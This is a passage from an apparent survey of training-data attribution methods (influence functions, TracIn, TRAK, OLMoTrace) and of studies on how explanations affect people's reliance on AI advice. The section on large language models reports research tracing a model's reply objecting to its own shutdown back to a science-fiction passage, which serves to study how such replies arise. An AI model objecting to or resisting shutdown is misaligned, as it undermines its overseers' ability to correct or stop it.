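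The estimates can be accurate with realistic amounts of data. Koh and Liang compared them with the results of retraining a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, and the two matched closely. For a neural network with about 2,600 parameters, the correlation was 0.86.

They also showed that influential training examples need not resemble the input. When an image network correctly classified a photograph of a clownfish, some of the most helpful training images were of dogs. In another test, they removed most of the children from a dataset of diabetic patients, then trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model made wrong predictions for many children. For one such error, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The problem was not clear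 from the model's weights, because 14 of its 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child.

### TracIn and TRAK

The Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out, but their approximation is still slow for large networks. TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, does without it. Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. TracIn adds up, over these checkpoints,

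TracIn(z, z′) = Σ η · g(z) · g(z′)

where η is the size of the training step. If the two gradients point the same way, a step that reduces the loss on z also reduces the loss on z′.

TracIn and the influence function can give opposite results about whether an example helped. Suppose the model of 1, 2 and 9 has one checkpoint from when its prediction was still 1 and another from the end of training, when it was 4. The right answer for the new case is again 3. The product of the gradients for the 9 is (1 − 9)(1 − 3) = 16 at the first checkpoint and (4 − 9)(4 − 3) = −5 at the second. With equal step sizes the total is positive, so the 9 is helpful according to TracIn but harmful according to the influence function. The results differ because the 9 pulled the prediction up towards 3 early in training but was holding it above 3 by the end.

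TracIn divides the improvement during training among the training examples, and does not estimate how the model would have turned out without z. Pruthi and colleagues regard this as an advantage when the data contain near-copies, because removing one copy changes little while the others remain, even though the copies together may matter a great deal.

"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" tested TracIn on a set of small photographs, 10% of which had been given the wrong label. A mislabelled example usually has a strong influence on its own loss, because nothing else in the data supports its label. When TracIn ranked the photographs by this self-influence, the top 20% contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer.

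Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, keep a correction for how the training examples overlap but make it much smaller. TRAK treats the network as if its output were a linear function of its parameters near their final values, so that each example can be represented by its gradient. A random projection compresses these gradients to short lists of numbers φ, roughly preserving how similar they are. A standard formula for logistic regression then gives each training example i the score

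score(i) = φ(z′) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

Φ is the table of compressed training gradients, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the right answer for example i. Examples that the model confidently gets right therefore score close to zero. Finally, TRAK averages over several models trained on random parts of the data and sets the smallest scores to zero.

Park and colleagues also proposed a test, the linear datamodeling score. They trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data. For each half, they predicted the output on z′ by adding up the scores of its examples. The test result is the rank correlation between these predictions and the real outputs. On image classifiers and a small language model, TRAK did about as well as a method that trains thousands of models, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. The test covers predictions of what happens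 when half the data is missing, which is easier to measure than the effect of one example.

### Are the estimates fragile?

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the good agreement with retraining did not extend to larger networks. On handwritten digits, they compared the estimated and actual effects of the 40 most influential training images. For one badly misjudged test image, the rank correlation was 0.87 with the 2,600-parameter network, 0.51 with a 44,000-parameter network and 0.22 with ResNet-50, a much deeper one. Removing weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, lowered the smallest network's correlation to 0.35. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15.

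The retraining may have caused part of this failure. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model a little longer on all its data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large can hide the effect of removing a single image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts. Three of them arise because the estimate and the retraining experiment describe different changes:

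- The estimate starts from the trained model, but full retraining starts from random parameters and may settle somewhere else.
- To make the Hessian invertible, developers add a damping term, which keeps the parameters near their current values.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, so further training changes the model even if nobody removes anything.

The other two parts are real approximation errors, one from treating the change as linear and one from computing H⁻¹ inexactly. The first three parts were much larger in the tested networks.

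They therefore compared the estimates with a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it, a program starts from the trained model and adjusts it to do worse on z, while penalising changes to its predictions on the training data and to its parameters:

PBRF = the θ that minimises (average change in training predictions) − (1/n) · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ_trained‖²

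For the mean of 1, 2 and 9 with λ = 0, this gives 1.5, the same as retraining. For neural networks, the two results differ widely. The table shows how well influence estimates correlated with the actual change in test loss on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
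| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen examples, one at a time. This is a harder test than Basu and colleagues', which used the most influential examples, because most random examples have tiny effects. Correlations based on 20 points are also noisy. Even so, the difference between the last column and the others is too large to dismiss.

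The reply shows that influence estimates measure, fairly accurately, how much the finished model's output would change if someone nudged the model to fit z less well. A high score still doesn't establish that a model trained without z would have produced a different output, which was the original interpretation and is what most readers of such an explanation would assume.

### Influence in large language models

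Earlier researchers had not applied influence functions to models with more than 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion. They approximated the Hessian layer by layer using EK-FAC, which replaces each layer's huge table with a combination of much smaller ones.

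One example was a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its subject. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a crew prepares to leave a computer named Hal, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. Both passages shared a theme with the reply but few words. The models had also generalised only in part, since a passage's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the reverse order.

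Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF rather than the results of retraining. They also searched only part of the training data, and they computed influence on the model before it was trained as an assistant, although the reply came from the model after that training. The Hal passage is therefore a good clue to the kind of text that influenced the reply, but weak evidence that the model would have produced a reply accepting shutdown if that story had been left out of the training data.

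Later tests on language models were less encouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions did poorly in most settings. The researchers blamed approximation errors and incomplete training, and also argued that changing a model's parameters does not always change its behaviour.

### Closer agreement with retraining

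Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) avoids most of these approximations by computing the derivative through the entire training run. This derivative, called a metagradient, shows for each training example how the output would change if that example had counted slightly more at every step. Its predictions are nearly exact by standard measures. But each output needs its own metagradient, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) looks for ways to recover many of them together.

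In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) learn small adjustments to a model's activations, each imitating the effect of training on a particular subset of the data. To explain an output, a program applies each adjustment and records how the output changes. It then uses lasso, the regression LIME uses to pick features, to find a small set of training examples that accounts for all the changes. This method can work only if few examples matter to each output, which Dagli and colleagues report is true of the datasets they examined. The largest setting had 1,000 subsets and about 11.4 million training examples.

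On models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE had a higher linear datamodeling score than the other methods tested and was over 12 times faster than the strongest of them. When the open model OLMo-2-7B wrote a flawed proof that √2 is irrational, STRIDE traced it to training texts that prove √3 and the cube root of 3 are irrational. This suggests that the model copied the structure of those proofs without adapting the algebra.

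*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that a high score on this test does not guarantee that a method finds more relevant examples, because the retraining results used for comparison vary at random.

### Removing a fact or a rule of grammar

In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested whether influential examples contain what the model needed to learn. They picked out every sentence they could find with a particular property, such as a type of grammatical construction, and trained one model with those sentences and one without. If only the first model got a test sentence right, it had probably learned to do so from the sentences left out of the second model's training data. They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences were among those left out. They used GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion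 tokens. Repeating all the experiments would take about 730 hours on a data-centre chip.

The results depended heavily on the property. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples had the same construction. For words like "himself" and "herself", the figure was at most 30%, while BM25, an ordinary keyword search, got 100%. For facts, such as which country Paris is in, the figure was at most 35%. Among the top ten for facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both.

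These figures understate how well the method works if a model also learns from indirect evidence. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself", though it doesn't contain "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Dai and colleagues that supports this. Removing influential sentences that lacked the construction lowered a model's accuracy more than removing random ones.

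However, the test also used a matched incorrect sentence for each correct one, which a user may not have. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. Without the incorrect sentence, the ranking was not good enough for two of the four grammatical properties. They also found that comparing gradients without a Hessian, as TracIn does, was consistently the weakest of three approaches.

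Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested the predictions on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They looked for the examples in the models' later training that most affected whether a model declines to answer an unanswerable question. One helpful example was a refusal to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted.

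But when the researchers kept the questions and rewrote the answers, the model's behaviour changed as they intended, and by much more than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples. The examples identified by the ranking therefore did matter to this behaviour, even though their scores did not predict the effect of removing them.

### Why a verbatim match is not a cause

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) instead searches trillions of tokens of training data for word-for-word matches with pieces of an output. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), it uses a suffix array, a sorted index for looking up any phrase quickly. It finds the longest matches and uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them. The reader can confirm every match in the documents themselves.

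A match shows that the text was available to the model during training, but not that the output depended on it. For example, the model that predicts a mean gives 4 when trained on 0, 4 and 8. This matches a training example exactly, but removing that example leaves the prediction at 4. When trained on 1, 2 and 9, the model also predicts 4, which matches none of the examples, yet removing any of them would change the prediction. Similarly, a common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, any one of which could be removed without changing the output. The Hal story, by contrast, shared few words with the reply it seems to have influenced.

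Small edits also break the match. When researchers renamed variables in code, OLMoTrace did well on stretches of seven tokens but did much worse than a competing method on stretches longer than 15, because each new name interrupted the matching text.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by a 32-billion-parameter model. Little of the text matched the training data. Of the tokens that did, 86% were in the model's written reasoning and only about 1% were in the decision itself, so the matches gave almost no information about where the decision came from.

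Matching is still the right way to check whether a model has reproduced a passage, because this can be done by comparing the texts without establishing what caused the output.

### Uses that survive

Influence estimates remain useful when someone will check each example they point to. Finding mislabelled data is the clearest case. Koh and Liang changed the labels on 10% of a set of emails and simulated a person checking the emails in order of influence. Checking in this order repaired the data faster than starting with the emails with the highest loss or checking at random. A wrong suggestion only wastes a check, as it does when an auditor uses a surrogate to look for faults. Bae and colleagues point out that this use doesn't depend on predicting the effect of retraining.

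Developers can also use the estimates to identify possible problems with a dataset as a whole, as with the four children. They can test whether a problem is real by changing the whole group of examples and retraining, using a smaller model if necessary. The faulty translations behind Claude's language switching are a similar case, although researchers found them by a different method.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that explanation is the distinctive use of these methods, because the examples that most influenced a model in the past may not be the best ones to train it on next. Developers who only want better training data may have simpler ways to choose it.

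The estimates are least suitable for assigning payment or blame for a single output. A writer who claims a share of the revenue from a model's answer may need to show that the answer would have been different without their book, but the estimates agree least with retraining for single examples in large networks. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors here could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame. Near-copies make the problem worse. If the training data contain ten copies of the book, removing any one of them might change nothing, and then even a perfect estimate of the effect of removal would be zero for each copy.

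## What people do with these explanations

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. Researchers test this by giving people explanations and measuring whether they can predict what the model will do, whether they follow its advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, or whether they say they trust or like it.

Measuring reliance takes two numbers. Suppose an AI system advises on yes/no decisions, and a share a of its advice is right. Anyone who overrules wrong advice then makes the right decision, so

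accuracy = a · (share of right advice followed) + (1 − a) · (share of wrong advice overruled)

In an experiment with an accurate AI, an explanation can look useful merely because it is persuasive. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a person who follows 80% of its right advice and overrules half of its wrong advice is right 74% of the time. An explanation that makes this person 10 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong, raises their accuracy to 80%. The person is no better at telling good advice from bad, and would do equally well by always following the AI. If the AI were right only half the time, the same explanation would leave the person's accuracy unchanged at 65%.

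Ratings of trust are less direct evidence that people make good decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes trust, a willingness to give the benefit of the doubt, from reliance, a willingness to depend on a system. More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, and a rating can't show whether it does.

### Choosing a classifier and spotting a bad one

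In the first experiments with LIME, people judged whole models. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, crowd workers chose which of two classifiers of posts about Christianity and atheism would work better on new text. One was the classifier that relied on words like "Posting", and the other had been trained after the researchers removed many such words. The first had the better test score, with 94.0% of held-out newsgroup posts right against 88.6%, but it did worse on web pages about the same subjects, with 57.3% right against 69.0%.

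In each of four settings, 100 workers tried to pick the better of two classifiers. Each worker saw up to six posts, with up to six important words marked for each classifier. Workers were good at this in all four settings, and did best when LIME selected the words and a second program selected varied posts. But every group saw explanations of some kind, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have chosen from the posts alone.

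Other crowd workers used LIME to repair the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore, which required no knowledge of machine learning. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

In the best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to call any animal in snow a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

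No group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway. The experiment also didn't include a reliable classifier, and explanations might have lowered trust in that too. Still, the change from 12 to 25 is large, and the students named the actual fault instead of just reporting a feeling. Finding a model's faults is the best-supported use of explanations so far, but it differs from using them to decide individual cases.

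### Predicting what the model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. In one test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other test, they saw the model's output for one input and predicted its output for an altered copy, first without an explanation and then with one. Half of the model's outputs were wrong, so participants could not succeed by working out the true answer.

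Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation: LIME, rules, prototypes, a path of small edits that flips the model's output, and a combination of all four. The models predicted whether a film review was positive and whether a person in a census earned more than $50,000. The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, who gave 2,166 responses.

On the census records, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points from a baseline of about 71%. The prototype method raised it by 10 points on altered copies, from about 63%. These were the only clear results among 20 overlapping comparisons, of which about one would pass the usual statistical test by chance. The margin of error on each gain was about 9 points. The prototype method also isn't a post-hoc explanation, because it is itself a classifier that decides by similarity to prototypes.

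LIME's gain on film reviews was only 1 point. One likely reason is that the important words in one review may not appear in another, whereas every census record has the same features, so a reader who learns how the model treats education can apply this to the next person. The IBM staff who tried to predict LlamaGuard's labels also read explanations of text, and they did little better than guessing.

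Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons. These ratings did not predict whether they would answer correctly. On the census records, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. The combined explanation received one of the highest ratings there, 5.1, but improved predictions by 0.3 points.

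### Agreement with right and wrong advice

By 2020, many researchers had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those experiments would have been more accurate alone than either the people alone or the people and AI together. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Crowd workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT admission exam. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task.

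The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was usually a set of words highlighted by LIME. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

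For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, the explanations raised accuracy by 5 points on the cases that the AI got wrong. Most of those cases were easy for people, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

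The researchers also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then followed the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, which would also have required them to find better answers.

In a more recent experiment, *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with AI support and gave some of them feature-based explanations. The explanations directly reduced the number of decisions that the AI's advice made worse. But they also made people trust the AI's competence more and assign it more of the responsibility, which led to over-reliance and more decisions made worse by the advice.

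### Similar cases compared with heatmaps and weights

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared heatmaps with similar images by asking 320 members of the public whether an image classifier's label was correct. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap of the important pixels, made by GradCAM or Extremal Perturbation. Others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class, or a control heatmap that marked the most prominent object without using the classifier.

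| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On the general images, the similar images helped people most, and GradCAM did about as well as the heatmap made without using the classifier. People could often spot a wrong label by looking at the similar images. For example, a bird labelled "lorikeet" lacked the blue and orange pattern of the lorikeets beside it. On dog breeds, the similar images made people less accurate, because few people can tell a Gordon setter from a nearly identical breed.

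The mix of images also affects the result. Two thirds of the labels in this test were wrong, including a third that the researchers had caused by altering the images. With so many errors, anything that makes people accept labels more often lowers their accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in the original dog dataset, people shown similar images did best, at 82.9%. A program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence scored 81.1%, and people shown heatmaps or confidence scores did worse than that. So the same explanation can be the best or nearly the worst on dog breeds, depending on how often the classifier is wrong.

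Machine learning researchers also did worse with heatmaps than with similar images, though the sample was very small. On the general images, six researchers shown similar images were right 76.7% of the time, and five others shown GradCAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) also found an advantage for similar cases. Their 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, guessed either people's incomes from census records or their professions from short biographies. Each judged 16 cases alone, then again with the AI's prediction. They also saw LIME's weights for half of the cases and, for the other half, the two nearest training cases, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The AI was right on ten of the 16.

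| Task | AI alone | People alone | With LIME | With two similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 62.5% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 62.5% | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

LIME explanations improved people's performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong, as Bansal and colleagues had found. Similar cases also improved performance when the AI was right, but made little difference when it was wrong.

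The detailed results suggest that the similar cases helped mainly by showing where the AI had failed before. On 23 occasions, the AI had been wrong about both similar cases. It was also wrong about the new case every time, and participants decided correctly in 20. On 33 other occasions, the AI was wrong about the new case but had been right about both similar ones, and participants decided correctly in only nine. LIME's weights don't show past failures, so the two explanations differed in how much information they gave as well as in kind. Chen and colleagues also had no group that saw only the AI's prediction, and they describe their figures as exploratory.

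Nguyen and colleagues took all their similar images from the predicted class, so the images could not reveal a past error in this way. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than feature weights, and point out that the studies used different kinds of examples, tasks and data. The practical lesson for a lender is to show both what the model predicted for similar applicants and what they later did, because either one alone can't warn a loan officer that the model tends to be wrong about such people.

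### Written explanations by language models

People seem to benefit from a written explanation only when they can check its argument. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they chose the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a heatmap or an explanation written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer, then fell slightly to 48.8% with the explanation. Confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, barely changed with the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 with the explanation.

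Cohen and colleagues then gave harder puzzles to 100 new participants and LSAT questions to 80 others, with 20 people in each group. In both tests, the AI was right on six of every ten items. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, explanations and probabilities for the LSAT questions. The table shows the groups for which the researchers report both kinds of reliance.

| Task and what people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
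|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, the differences between kinds of support were not statistically significant. On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations were clearly better than the other kinds of support, and people who read them scored higher than the AI's own 60%. They followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, which a merely persuasive explanation would not achieve. They still missed more than half of its errors.

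This result appears to conflict with that of Bansal and colleagues, who found no benefit from explanations on LSAT questions. But their explanations were written by people. Cohen and colleagues reused those explanations for their expert group, which did far worse than the group that read ChatGPT-5's, so the task alone can't account for the difference between the studies. The newer model may write arguments that are easier to follow and have flaws that are easier to see. Bansal and colleagues also limited each explanation to two sentences and showed their comparison group the AI's confidence. The new study had only 20 people in each group, so its result needs a larger replication.

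A reader can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself, but many decisions at work offer no such check. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade press report, describes an experiment in which evaluators decided which ideas should advance to the next stage. Seeing an AI's recommendations made them more likely to follow them, and written explanations increased this further, especially when the AI recommended rejection. As a result, the evaluators turned down substantially more ideas that an independent panel of experts thought should have advanced.

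The wording of the explanation may matter too. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) suggests having a language model argue for and against a claim instead of recommending a decision, and cites evidence that this can reduce over-reliance without eliminating it. One reason for caution is that when Bansal and colleagues tested explanations for two answers, people agreed with the AI less but did not make better decisions.

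### What the meta-analyses find

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks in a meta-analysis, a method that helps when single studies are small and disagree. In comparisons with 4,589 participants, people did better with an AI's prediction and explanation than with no help. Other comparisons, with 7,706 participants, tested predictions with explanations against predictions alone, and the average gain from adding explanations was small. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the real gain may be even smaller.

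Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, but the choice may still matter. The experiments by Nguyen and by Chen both count as tests of examples, although one showed only images from the predicted class and the other showed the AI's past errors. Averaging over such different displays can hide what makes one of them work.

Two larger reviews cover help from AI in general. Both measure effects in standard deviations, where about 0.5 is usually considered medium-sized. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. Combining them produced gains when people were better than the AI and losses when the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) updated this work for generative AI, using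 AI agents to search for and analyse the studies. It included 420 papers and found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two by 0.35.

The 2026 review also found larger gains over people alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. This result is not directly comparable to Haag's small effect, which came from comparing advice with and without an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues compared groups of experiments that differed in many other ways, and they warn that their result does not establish a cause. Explanations could also produce a gain over people alone by making people defer to a better AI. The review found larger gains when the AI was better than the people, as one would expect if they were deferring to it.

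Differences between participants may explain some of the remaining conflict. In the 2026 review, crowd workers gained less from AI than other people did. Bansal and colleagues used crowd workers, while Chen and colleagues mostly recruited people who understood how such models fail. Chen's participants also spoke their thoughts aloud during the task, which may have made them think harder. Expertise alone may not be the reason. Nguyen and colleagues gave machine-learning researchers the same task and explanations as the public, and the researchers did about as well as the public with similar images and worse with GradCAM, but this is weak evidence because there were only 11 researchers.

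### Liking an explanation

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Individual experiments can show larger effects. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), average trust in a code-review tool was 3.99 out of 5 with full explanations and 3.41 with none. Whether this added trust is desirable depends on how often the tool is right.

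Explanations can lead people to rate an AI's help as more useful without clearly improving their decisions. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI's help useful when it came with expert-written explanations adapted to the AI's confidence, compared with 57% when it came with the confidence alone, but their decisions were not significantly better.

An explanation can improve users' opinions of a program even when the program has just failed. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a program tries to recognise what people draw. When it failed, some users saw other people's drawings of the intended object. These users felt that they understood the program better and thought it more capable. Drawings of other objects that resembled the user's own did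 not always improve opinions, possibly because they exposed the program's limits, which a person would need to know to decide when to rely on it.

Help that improves decisions may be less pleasant to use. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that made people think harder before accepting an AI's advice, for example by slowing them down. People relied on the AI more appropriately but rated the experience worse. A company that chose its explanations by user satisfaction could reject the version that led to better decisions.
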